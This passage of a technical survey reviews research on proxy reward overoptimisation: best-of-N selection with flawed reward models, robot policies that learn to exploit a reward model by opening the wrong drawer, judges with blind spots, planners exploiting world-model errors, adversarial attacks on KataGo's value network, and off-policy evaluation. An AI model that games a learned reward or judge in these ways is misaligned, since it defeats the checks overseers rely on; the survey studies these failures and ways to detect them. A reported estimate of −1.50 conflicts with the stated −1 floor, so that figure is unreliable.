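A formula based on ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%. The square root was significantly better only for the two larger proxies. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fit fell to around 95%, and ln M was slightly ahead for the smallest proxy. The evidence is therefore strong for slow, roughly logarithmic growth but weaker for the square root. Aouad and colleagues simulated the ideal result of reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed pool of answers, without training any policies.

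A designer can't use this law to choose a stopping point. Each data point is the best result across all tested values of N, and finding it required gold labels for the chosen answers. The theory predicts how K should grow with M, but the actual limit depends on p, which nobody knows for a real task.

### Best-of-N as an average over score ranks

An exact formula for best-of-N works for any proxy, however its errors are distributed. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this formula, which comes from earlier work, in their preprint *Whether or Where?* to determine when more candidates make outcomes worse.

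Give each answer a quantile u, the share of possible answers to the same prompt that have a lower proxy score. A randomly drawn answer is equally likely to have any quantile between 0 and 1. Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at quantile u. An answer at quantile u wins if all N − 1 others score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Since any of the N candidates could be the winner, the winner's quantile has density N × u^(N−1). The average true value of the winner is therefore

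V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

With one candidate, every quantile has equal weight. With 64, there is a 47% chance that the winner comes from the top 1%.

The formula implies that V(N) can fall only if Q falls somewhere. An extra candidate matters only if it beats the current best, so the effect of adding a candidate to the existing N depends mostly on how Q changes near quantile N/(N + 1).

Suppose true value rises steadily with the score, from 0 towards 1, except that the highest-scoring 5% of answers have a value of 0. The proxy still puts about 90% of random pairs in the right order. The formula gives V(N) = N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N+1), which is 0.45 for a random pick and peaks at 0.62 with four candidates. With 32 candidates it falls to 0.18, much worse than choosing at random.

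### Normal, Laplace and heavy-tailed errors

Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an independent error, and true values have an upper limit. A very high score could then come from a good answer with a large error or from a bad answer with an even larger one. Whether Q falls at the highest scores depends on how much less likely the larger error is.

- **Normal errors.** Larger errors become rarer at an increasing rate, so at extreme scores the good answer is by far the likelier explanation. V(N) keeps rising towards the best possible value, though very slowly.
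- **Laplace errors.** Each extra unit of error is less likely by the same factor, however large the error already is. V(N) therefore rises to a plateau. If half of all answers are correct, a correct answer is worth one unit and the factor is 2.7, the share of correct picks never exceeds 73%.
- **Heavy-tailed errors.** Among very large errors, one more unit makes hardly any difference to the probability. Extreme scores then contain almost no information about true value, and V(N) eventually falls back to the value of a random pick. If half of all answers are correct and the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the best number of candidates is 11.

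Gui and colleagues simulated these cases with up to 512 candidates, and the results agreed with the theory. A higher overall correlation between proxy and truth delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails they tested, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 candidates to 32.

Normally distributed errors can also cause a decline if their size depends on the true value. If bad answers have more variable scores than good ones, most of the extreme scores will belong to bad answers, and best-of-N can end up worse than a random pick. In one simulation of this kind, the proxy had a rank accuracy of 0.83, but results got worse beyond 32 candidates.

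### Tests on public data, and a cap on N

To see how common such declines are with real reward models, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public data set that records whether each answer is correct. It has 32 answers per prompt, written by four language models, for five tasks: competition maths, graduate-level science, general knowledge exams, Python programming and following instructions. They tested 13 reward models on each task, making 65 pairs of task and model.

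The measure for each pair was the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring of the 32, minus the share among all 32. A negative result means the top-scoring answers were correct less often than the full set. Only six pairs had a negative result, all in programming.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Top four minus average (points) | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
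| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Random guessing gives a rank accuracy of 0.5, so an ordinary ranking test on these programs would have flagged all six. For four of them the best N is 1, so any selection by the proxy made results worse. Only Eurus-7B had a statistically clear rise followed by a fall.

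Whether a reward model failed also depended on which language model had written the programs. Eurus-7B's top four programs were 13.0 points better than average when Llama-3-8B had written the candidates, but 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku had. A proxy that passes on one planner's candidates can therefore fail on another's. The faulty programs near the top tended to be longer than other faulty programs and were more likely to parse and include documentation, though this doesn't prove that polish caused their high scores.

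Gui and colleagues then turned the measurement into a rule for limiting N:

1. Split the prompts into two halves.
2. On the first half, compare the top four answers with the average.
3. If the top four are worse, choose the N from 1 to 32 with the best results on that half. Otherwise keep N at 32.
4. Measure the effect on the second half, then repeat with the halves swapped.

A pool of 32 labelled answers is enough to estimate the result for every N up to 32, which is a simple case of estimating a new plan's value from logged decisions. For the six failing pairs, the cap raised the share of correct picks by 9.2 points compared with N = 32. A softer rule, which chooses among all 32 answers but gives more weight to those with higher scores, gained the same amount. Comparing the top four with the average predicted where a cap would help with an AUC of 0.983, where AUC is the probability of ranking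 a randomly chosen case that the cap helps above one that it doesn't. Plain rank accuracy reached 0.972, which is too close to show which predictor is better.

The rule provides no assurance for N above 32. The earlier flaw, present in 0.1% of plans, would determine about 3% of picks from 32 candidates but nearly all picks from 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove that for any V(N) curve measured up to some N, there is another curve that is almost identical up to that point but later falls back to the average. In one of their simulations, which had a mildly heavy-tailed error, the results were still improving at 512 candidates even though the theory guarantees an eventual decline.

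### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

An exploited proxy can show signs other than a falling gold score. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on robot arms, found that true success and a particular kind of failure can rise together.

In Luo and colleagues' main task, a simulated arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The proxy is Robometer, a reward model that judges from eight camera frames whether the robot has followed the instruction. The simulator's record of the drawers provides the true outcome. They trained the robot's policy by reinforcement learning, using either Robometer or the simulator's measure of task completion as the reward. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1% it failed but opened the upper drawer further.

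| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both usual checks would have missed this. The success rate rose during training, and before training Robometer separated successes from failures well, with an AUC of 0.85. But most of those failures achieved very little, and Robometer gave them low scores. Its AUC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures was only 0.54.

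The explanation uses the known optimum for reinforcement learning with a penalty on divergence, where each attempt's frequency is multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Here r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Under light pressure, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so both outcomes had to become more common at first, at nearly the same relative rate. Under stronger pressure, the outcome with the highest-scoring attempts comes to dominate. In a more restricted version of the drawer task, those attempts were wrong-drawer failures, and success fell.

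This suggests that before training, the designer can run the initial policy, label the outcomes, and check whether any type of failure scores higher on average than the attempts it would replace. This test needed between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in one training run. Its predictions were right in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of them in advance. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby, and they predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

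The trained policies behaved similarly on a physical robot. In 120 trials of each policy type, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after Robometer training, but only to 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. The 14-point gap between the two kinds of training has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, they put back every object that the instruction didn't mention, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new ones. Opening the upper drawer then earned nothing, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. Both the test and the fix work only for failures that a designer has thought of. If nobody had made a category for wrong drawers, those attempts would have counted as ordinary failures, and the test would not have detected the problem.

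### Fewer failures, but harder ones to detect

Training a policy can also make a judge less reliable even when the judge plays no part in the training. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, another preprint, studied a simulated arm that places a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged from the final camera frame whether the arm had succeeded. Sometimes the gripper was still holding the cube above the tray floor, a failure Guan and colleagues call a hover.

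The policy was a short script with adjustable settings, such as the height at which to release the cube. In each round, Guan and colleagues ran 100 attempts, kept those that the simulator confirmed as successes, and refitted the settings to them. They recorded the judge's verdicts but did not use them. These are averages over 20 repetitions of the experiment:

| | Without training | With training |
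|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, as a share of attempts | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepted, as a share of attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Hovers that the judge accepted, as a share of hovers | 31.1% | 50.0% |

Training made undetected hovers rarer overall, but the judge missed a larger share of the hovers that remained. Applying the original miss rate to the trained policy would give an estimate of undetected hovers in about 0.5% of attempts, but the true figure was 0.9%.

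The reason was the cube's height. If the bottom of the cube is below the tray's rim, the rim can hide the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Training increased the share of hovers below the rim from 31% to 53%. An earlier test of the judge had found no blind spot because the judge accepted none of the prepared failures, but every hover among those failures was above the rim.

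Refitting the settings to all attempts, successful or not, raised the judge's miss rate to 41%, so roughly half of the increase came from the fitting procedure rather than from selecting successes. The main result also comes from one judge, one task and one camera angle, with 175 hovers after training. The failures that remain after training might be different for a neural network policy.

Guan and colleagues also ran experiments in which the judge did choose the training data. To test whether it mattered which attempts the judge got wrong, they compared its real verdicts with shuffled ones that had the same number of errors of each kind. In one setting, final success was 75.8% with the real verdicts and 92.8% with the shuffled ones. The difference was clear in four of eight settings. Random errors partly cancel out, but errors that always favour the same failure train the policy to repeat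 it.

Stricter judging did not reliably help. In one setting, a very high acceptance threshold rejected so many real successes that final success fell from 91.4% to 72.8%. A second camera view helped more consistently, and in the worst setting it raised success from 75.6% to 94.0%. Guan and colleagues note that the second view required extra information and an extra query to the judge.

### A judge that stayed calibrated

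Optimisation does not always undermine the proxy. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a preprint from the company FuturixAI, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems using a judge that estimates, without access to the answer key, the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models, so that about 80% of the answers it rated at 0.8 would be correct, and then left it unchanged.

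After 100 training steps, accuracy on a standard maths test had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key itself gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards improved accuracy by only 0.65 points, which could be chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor also compared the judge's estimates with the answer key on 25,600 answers that the policy produced during training. The average gap between the estimated probability and the actual share of correct answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model. The gap between reward and truth stayed stable as the policy changed, and they found no sign that the policy was exploiting the judge.

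This is the right place to measure calibration because the answers came from the policy during optimisation. But the optimisation pressure was fairly light, and the judge was about fifteen times the size of the policy. A small model may be unable to produce wrong answers that a much larger judge would accept, at least within 100 steps. The company was also testing its own product.

Calibration was worse on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the original model mostly got wrong, the judge's average estimate was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The policy still improved, reaching 74.1% compared with 75.3% for training on the answer key, a difference small enough to be chance. A judge can therefore be well calibrated over a whole training run but overconfident on the problems where wrong answers are most common.

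### When the gold judge is also a proxy

Gao and colleagues' gold model was itself a reward model, so optimisation can expose its errors too. For example, if the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, selecting long answers raises both scores and is counted as an improvement. Such shared errors are plausible because the proxies had the same kind of architecture as the gold model and learned from its labels. Answers selected from 60,000 candidates may also be as unusual for the gold model as for the proxy. People might have noticed the quality falling before the gold score fell.

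Experiments with a gold model measure how well a weaker model reproduces a stronger one's judgements under optimisation pressure. They are useful for comparing proxies, planners and amounts of data, but they can't establish how much optimisation pressure is safe when the goal is to satisfy people.

Answer keys and simulators avoid most of this problem, but they exist only for tasks with checkable outcomes, and a designer mainly needs a proxy for the other tasks. Applying these results to those tasks assumes that a proxy which withstands optimisation where outcomes can be checked will also withstand it where they can't. Gui and colleagues' data are a reason to doubt this. None of the six reward models that failed on programming had a negative result on any of the other four tasks, so a designer with answer keys only for those four would have had no warning from the top-four test.

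## Experiments on planners that search with a learned cost or value

In most of the experiments so far, the proxy judged finished answers or attempts. A robot planner has to compare actions before the robot takes them, and outside a simulator it can only predict their results. Many recent systems learn both a world model, which predicts the result of a sequence of actions, and a cost, which measures how far that result is from the goal. Such a planner can fail because either the prediction or the cost is wrong.

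### Planning in a latent world model

A *latent* world model works with compressed descriptions of images. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called its encoding, and a predictor estimates how an action changes that list. LeWorldModel, a small system from 2026 that most of the studies below use, describes an image with 192 numbers. In its usual set-up, the planner

1. encodes the current image and an image of the goal;
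2. draws 300 random sequences of actions, each covering the next 25 time steps;
3. uses the predictor to calculate the encoding at the end of each sequence, which researchers call an *imagined* state because no camera recorded it;
4. scores each sequence by the squared distance between the imagined state and the goal's encoding;
5. keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost and draws 300 new ones that resemble them, for 30 rounds in all;
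6. carries out the resulting sequence, takes a new image and starts again.

This search procedure is the cross-entropy method (CEM). It scores 9,000 sequences for each plan, so the optimisation pressure is considerable. The latent distance in step 4 is a proxy for the number of steps the agent still needs, and it is a good one only if states with similar encodings are also close in reality.

### Where latent distance stops working

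TwoRoom is a simulated task in which a dot has to reach a goal, often by going through a doorway into another room. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), an August preprint by an independent researcher, investigates why LeWorldModel handles near goals well and far ones badly. The planner reached 47 of 50 goals (94%) when the goal image came from 25 steps later in a recorded episode, but only 13 of 50 (26%) when it came from 100 steps later.

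The predictor was not the main problem. On recorded clips, its error after 75 steps was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved, and the planner never looks more than 25 steps ahead. Singh then tested the cost without any planning, by comparing latent distance with true distance for 7,140 pairs of positions:

| True distance (arena units) | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
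| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

Latent distance stops rising at about 80 units and falls beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal can lower the cost. The fall is under 4%, and the flat stretch before it would probably be enough to leave the planner without guidance. Consistent with this, the planner reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of the 37 failures at 100 steps, the dot finished farther from the goal than it had started.

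These averages hide regions where the planner can get stuck. The preprint *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) mapped the cost of every position in TwoRoom for individual goals. It found low-cost areas both around the goal and far from it, for example along a far wall or beside the doorway. In every failed run, the dot got stuck in one region. For one goal, the rank correlation between cost and the length of the shortest path was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole map.

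The encodings contain the information the planner needs, but the squared distance over all 192 numbers uses it poorly. Singh fitted a linear formula that recovered the dot's position from those numbers with an average error of 1.7 units.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026), another preprint, proves that better prediction doesn't necessarily fix this. Multiplying the first number in every encoding by ten, and adjusting the predictor to match, leaves a perfect world model's predictions perfect but changes the distances. If goal A differs from the current state only by 1 in the first number, and goal B only by 2 in the second, A is closer before the change and B is closer after it. Prediction accuracy therefore can't show whether latent distance is a good cost. Sommer and Schilling add that any symmetric distance must be wrong for some tasks, because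 getting from one state to another can be easy while getting back is impossible.

Singh also compared four checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights). Their success at 100 steps followed the rank correlation between latent and true distance:

| Checkpoint | Rank correlation | Success at 100 steps | One-step prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's Run 2 | 0.87 | 80% | 0.83 |
| Singh's Run 0 | 0.85 | 66% | not given |
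| Singh's main checkpoint | 0.45 | 26% | 0.12 |
| Original authors' release | 0.42 | 14% | 0.41 |

Singh also says that checkpoints with more accurate predictions succeeded less often, but the last two rows don't fit that. The match between success and rank correlation is only suggestive, because two orderings of four checkpoints would match by chance one time in 24, each checkpoint came from a single training run, and the two good ones differed from the other two in several training settings.

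### A cost learned from time

Singh next replaced the cost and left the encoder and predictor unchanged. One replacement used the linear formula to estimate positions and measured the straight-line distance between them. The other was a small neural network that learned from recorded episodes to predict how many time steps apart two images were. It needed no information about positions. These are the results for goals 100 steps away, on 50 episodes each:

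| Cost | Singh's main checkpoint | Original authors' release |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between estimated positions | 88% | 70% |
| Predicted time separation | 98% | 34% |

On Singh's checkpoint, the time-based cost also reached 98% at 25 steps, so distance to the goal no longer mattered. Singh attributes its advantage over the position-based cost to the wall. For pairs of positions the same distance apart, the time-based cost was 24% higher on average if the wall lay between them, whereas squared latent distance was 4% lower. Straight-line distance ignores the wall. The explanation is plausible, but the time-based and position-based costs differed by only five episodes out of 50, which could be chance.

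On the original release, the time-based cost did much worse than the position-based one. The network had learned from encodings of real images, but the planner applied it to imagined states. Singh measured the effect on held-out pairs of images. On Singh's own checkpoint, the network's average error rose by 3%, from 12.5 time steps with real encodings to 12.9 with imagined ones. On the original release, whose predictor is less accurate, the error rose by 74%, from 10.4 to 18.0. A designer who tested only on real images would have expected the cost to work better on the original release than on Singh's checkpoint.

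This mismatch does not explain the whole shortfall, because the 34% comes from a version that Singh had already retrained on both real and imagined states. Retraining cut the gap to 11%, with an error of 8.2 steps on imagined states, lower than the 12.9 steps of the network that reached 98% on the other checkpoint. Singh suggests that the neural network extrapolates badly when imagined states drift away from real encodings, and that a linear formula does better. Another possible reason is that the planner searches thousands of action sequences for the lowest cost, and may therefore pick states with larger errors than those in the retraining and the test, which followed recorded actions.

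All of this comes from one simple environment, and Singh tried the new costs on only two of the four checkpoints.

### Distances along a graph

You et al. tested a different repair on four simulated tasks. They suggest that the encodings lie on a curved surface, so two states can be far apart along the surface but close in a straight line, like opposite ends of a bent strip of paper. Their cost measures distance along the surface. To calculate it, they encode 5,000 training images, connect two images if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and take the length of the shortest path through these connections. The world model needs no further training.

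They also ran a version in which a simulator carried out every candidate sequence, so the predictions were exact and any remaining difference between the two costs could not come from prediction errors. The table gives success rates at the longest distance tested for each task. The results with learned predictions use 300 start-goal pairs, and those with exact predictions use 100.

| Task | Latent distance | Graph distance | Latent distance, exact predictions | Graph distance, exact predictions |
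|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 75 steps | 27.3% | 94.6% | 19% | 100% |
| Reacher (moving a two-joint arm), 100 steps | 80.6% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Cube (moving a cube with an arm), 100 steps | 34.8% | 50.6% | 38% | 74% |
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block), 100 steps | 12.8% | 27.9% | 13% | 36% |

When the planner minimized latent distance, exact predictions hardly helped, and in TwoRoom they made the results slightly worse. You and your colleagues suggest that prediction errors sometimes happened to give a useful move a low latent distance. Searching four times as many candidates with latent distance added at most 3.2 points on any task.

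The graph cost also penalises imagined states far from any training image, which may stop the planner from exploiting prediction errors. To test whether this could have explained the cost's success, You and colleagues kept the penalty but replaced the paths with straight lines. The gain in TwoRoom at 75 steps fell from 67 points to 14, so most of the improvement came from the paths.

Two more training runs and the original authors' release gave similar results, which is better evidence than Singh's single runs. The smallest gain in TwoRoom at 75 steps was 55 points, because one graph had two connections that passed through the wall. The planner reached 16% of the goals whose shortest path used those connections, compared with 96% of the others. All the starts and goals came from episodes in the world model's training data, so the study doesn't show how the graph cost performs in new surroundings.

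### Learned critics, curricula and second opinions

Sommer and Schilling trained a *critic*, a network that estimates the number of steps to the goal, on recorded episodes. They tested it with two world models, LeWorldModel and PLDM. Simply giving CEM the critic in place of latent distance had mixed results:

| Task and world model | CEM with latent distance | CEM with critic |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 100 steps, LeWorldModel | 13.3% | 73.0% |
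| TwoRoom, 100 steps, PLDM | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| Reacher, 25 steps, LeWorldModel | 98.7% | 88.0% |
| Reacher, 25 steps, PLDM | 96.7% | 75.3% |

This critic also learned from real encodings, but the planner applied it to imagined states. That mismatch may have contributed to the losses, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Sommer and Schilling trained a planner to improve its plans against such a critic, and it did much better than CEM, scoring 99.3% and 94.0% on the two TwoRoom tests. It trained only on recorded data, but they chose which saved version to use by running 43,200 simulated episodes for each setting, so the final result depended on many outcome labels for the planner's own behaviour.

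The learned planner also exploited errors in the world model. In the Cube task, LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the arm even though the grasp had missed it. The imagined state looked like a success, so no cost could detect the error from that state alone. Sommer and Schilling recorded the planner's attempts, trained the world models further on them and retrained the planner. Success at 25 steps rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM. A robot that did nothing would have succeeded in 56% of the same tests, which makes these rates less impressive.

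*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) is a preprint on two simulated mazes. Because latent distance works near the goal, Mylonas and Spyropoulos first ran the planner from nearby starting points. They trained a small network to give later images on a successful route a lower cost than earlier ones. They then ran the planner with the improved cost from starting points farther away, and repeated the process at increasing distances. On 50 new cases per maze, success rose from 54% to 98% in one and from 82% to 96% in the other. In the first maze, which resembles TwoRoom, most of the gain came from goals in the opposite room, where success rose from 6 of 25 to 24 of 25.

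This method collects data where the planner goes, but each run needs a signal that the goal was reached. The first maze took 6,121 runs. Mylonas and Spyropoulos warn that the number of starting points needed would grow quickly in tasks with more dimensions than a ball's position.

In the preprint *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) add a second cost to the planner's latent cost. A separate network estimates physical quantities such as positions from each imagined state, and the second cost compares these estimates with the goal. One example from Push-T shows why this might help. CEM found a plan with a latent cost of 4.40, lower than the 4.75 of an expert's plan, but its largest action was 2.3 times the expert's largest.

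Across four tasks with 50 trials each, the planner succeeded in 96.5% of trials with both costs, 91.0% with latent distance alone and 52.0% with the second cost alone. CEM succeeded in 77.0%, so most of the improvement over it came from a better search, which started from a network's imitation of expert actions. Success also depended on the second cost's weight. On Reacher, the success rate was 86% without the second cost, 68% at two moderate weights and 92% at the chosen weight. In a new set of 100 trials per task, the full system succeeded in 94.8% and CEM in 77.5%.

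### Block pushing on a physical robot

All these tests of repaired costs took place in simulation. The evidence from a physical robot comes from a preprint, *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (Gao, Yang and Kingston, 2026), which keeps latent distance as the cost but changes the search. The robot pushes a block across a table and sometimes must first move around the block, which can increase the latent distance to the goal. CEM tends to miss such detours because it keeps refining the action sequences that already look best. A tree search keeps many partial plans and is designed to extend them into states it has rarely visited.

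Tree search solved 29 of 30 problems on the robot, while CEM and a similar method, MPPI, each solved 23. On the 10 problems that needed a detour, tree search solved 9 and the other methods each solved 5. These samples are small. If the methods were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one on detours would arise by chance about 14% of the time, and one at least as large as the overall difference about 5% of the time.

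The result suggests that a cost can be misleading at middle distances without ruining the plan, provided the search can get past them. But this search still uses latent distance to test whether it has reached the goal. If a state far from the goal had almost the same encoding as the goal, a wider search would be more likely to find that state and treat it as the goal.

### A value network beaten at Go

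In the board game Go, the rules determine exactly which position follows each move, so any error comes from judging positions. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, searches through possible moves and uses a *value network* to estimate who will win from the positions they lead to. The network learned from millions of games that KataGo played against itself, each labelled with the winner.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it lost to human amateurs. It won by steering the game into a kind of position that self-play had rarely produced and that KataGo evaluated incorrectly. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed high until shortly before it lost. More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness.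 The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs without further training.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. For each one, they trained a new attacker against the defended program:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding positions from the known attack to the training data | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
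| Replacing the network with one of a different design | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood the new ones. Most of the successful new attacks exploited variations of the original weakness. Labels for the discovered failures therefore did not correct the value network's estimates across the wider class of similar failures.

In Go, unlike in the robot tasks, an opponent searched for the network's errors. KataGo's own search would rarely have led it into the positions where those errors occurred. The win rates measure what a determined adversary can do, and KataGo remained superhuman against ordinary opponents. A planner without an adversary faces a weaker test, although its own search for low costs can also lead it to errors in the learned cost.

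### Two checks before planning

A designer can detect both of the problems in Singh's study before the planner takes a single action.

The first check is whether the cost orders states correctly over the whole range of distances the planner has to cover. The designer takes pairs of recorded states, calculates the true distance between them and checks whether the cost keeps rising with it. Singh did this on an ordinary laptop. A single overall figure can hide local failures. When Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested the original latent distance on new maze layouts, it ordered 71.9% of all pairs of positions correctly, but only 48.5% of pairs in the room opposite the goal, which is no better than guessing. Their trained cost raised these figures to 85.8% and 77.1%. They did not run the planner on the new layouts, so it is unknown whether this improved ordering is good enough.

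A few errors can mislead a planner, so it also helps to look for individual states far from the goal that have a lower cost than all the states around them, or for steps that shorten the route but raise the cost. Near the doorways in the new layouts, 39.2% of useful steps raised the original cost and 15.6% raised the trained cost. In one of You and colleagues' tests, a graph with a single connection through the wall had a success rate 22 points lower than the standard graph. The two graphs also differed in other ways, so the single connection may not explain the whole drop.

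This check needs a true distance, which a simulator can usually provide. If the only data are recordings from a physical robot, the number of steps between two images is an upper limit on the distance, because the robot may have taken a detour.

The second check is whether the cost gives similar scores to a real state and the imagined version of it. The designer starts from a recorded image, uses the predictor to imagine the result of the recorded actions, and scores both the imagined state and the real one against the same goal. Singh found the increases of 3% and 74% this way. The test is mild because the world model has seen the recorded actions in training. If a simulator is available, the designer can repeat the test with the planner's chosen actions, and can also substitute exact predictions to find out how many failures come from the cost.

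Neither check covers situations missing from the recordings. For example, a test of KataGo's value network on positions from its own games would have contained few of the positions used to beat it.

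## Estimating a new plan's value from logged decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of decisions made under an old policy to estimate the average outcome a new policy would have achieved. For example, a hospital with no simulator for testing a new treatment policy can use its records of past patients, their treatments and their outcomes. A policy here is any rule for choosing an action in each situation, so a planner counts as one. The records contain real outcome labels, but only for the actions the old policy chose.

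### Three estimators

Suppose 1,000 patients each had a 10% chance of receiving treatment B and otherwise received treatment A. The hospital wants to know how many would have recovered if everyone had received B. In the records, 100 patients received B and 60 of them recovered.

*Importance weighting* gives each record a weight w, which is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action divided by the probability that the old policy would:

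V = (1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = new(aᵢ | xᵢ) ÷ old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of records, x is the situation, a is the action and y is the outcome. Patients who received B have a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 and the others have a weight of 0, so the estimate is 60 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.6. This method requires the correct probabilities for the old policy. It also requires overlap, which means the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. Finally, it assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave B to patients who looked healthier and didn't record how healthy they looked, B will seem better than it is.

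A *fitted outcome model*, μ̂(x, a), predicts the outcome of each action in each situation. The analyst averages its predictions for the new policy's actions:

V = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₐ new(a | xᵢ) × μ̂(xᵢ, a)

Every patient contributes to this estimate, so it is usually less noisy. But the model, like a planner's proxy, must be accurate for the actions the new policy takes, even those that are rare in the records.

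The *doubly robust* estimator starts with the model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

V = (1/n) × Σᵢ [Σₐ new(a | xᵢ) × μ̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

If the model predicts a 50% chance of recovery on B for every patient, the first part is 0.5. Of the 100 patients who received B, 60 recovered, 10 more than the model predicted, so the correction adds 10 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 and the estimate is again 0.6. With enough data, this estimator is accurate if either the weights or the model is correct. It can't correct for unrecorded reasons for the old policy's choices.

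### How much of the data counts

The *effective sample size* is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, (Σw)² ÷ Σw². In the example it is 1,000² ÷ (100 × 10²) = 100, the number of patients who received B, but it can be much smaller than the number of matching records. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026), a preprint on policies that treat a fixed share of people, gives a formula for large samples. If q is the old policy's probability of taking the new policy's action, the effective sample size as a share of all records is 1 divided by the average of 1/q.

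Suppose q is 98% for 60% of people and 2% for everyone else. About 60% of the records match the new policy, but the effective sample size is only about 5% of the total. The few matching records from the second group each have a weight of about 50, so each one has a large effect on the estimate.

The effective sample size can be much smaller in real medical data. In the preprint *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained a policy to choose among six drug options for 44,894 stroke patients in a Korean registry. The effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, well below a common rule of thumb of at least 10%. Rhee attributes this to rarely used options, such as anticoagulants alone, which only 2.5% of patients received.

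That policy makes only two decisions per patient. A longer plan's weight is the product of the weights of all its decisions. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a preprint survey, that if the weights at each step are independent and have the same distribution, the average squared weight grows exponentially with the number of steps. If one decision halves the effective sample size, ten such decisions divide it by 1,024. If a robot planner commits to one exact sequence of 25 continuous actions, a log will almost never contain that sequence, so the estimate has to come from the outcome model alone.

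*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026, preprint) studies a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The policy sets doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours, about ten times per patient. A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight treatments, and a learned critic picks the one with the highest estimated value, so this is best-of-N with N = 8. Before the critic picks, a filter removes treatments on which two parts of the critic disagree strongly, unless that would remove all eight.

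The test set had 500 patients. Survival counts as 1 and death as −1, with a small discount for time, so no policy's true value can be above 1 or below −1.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate (95% interval) | Fitted model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | −1.50 (−2.00 to 0.84) | 0.40 |
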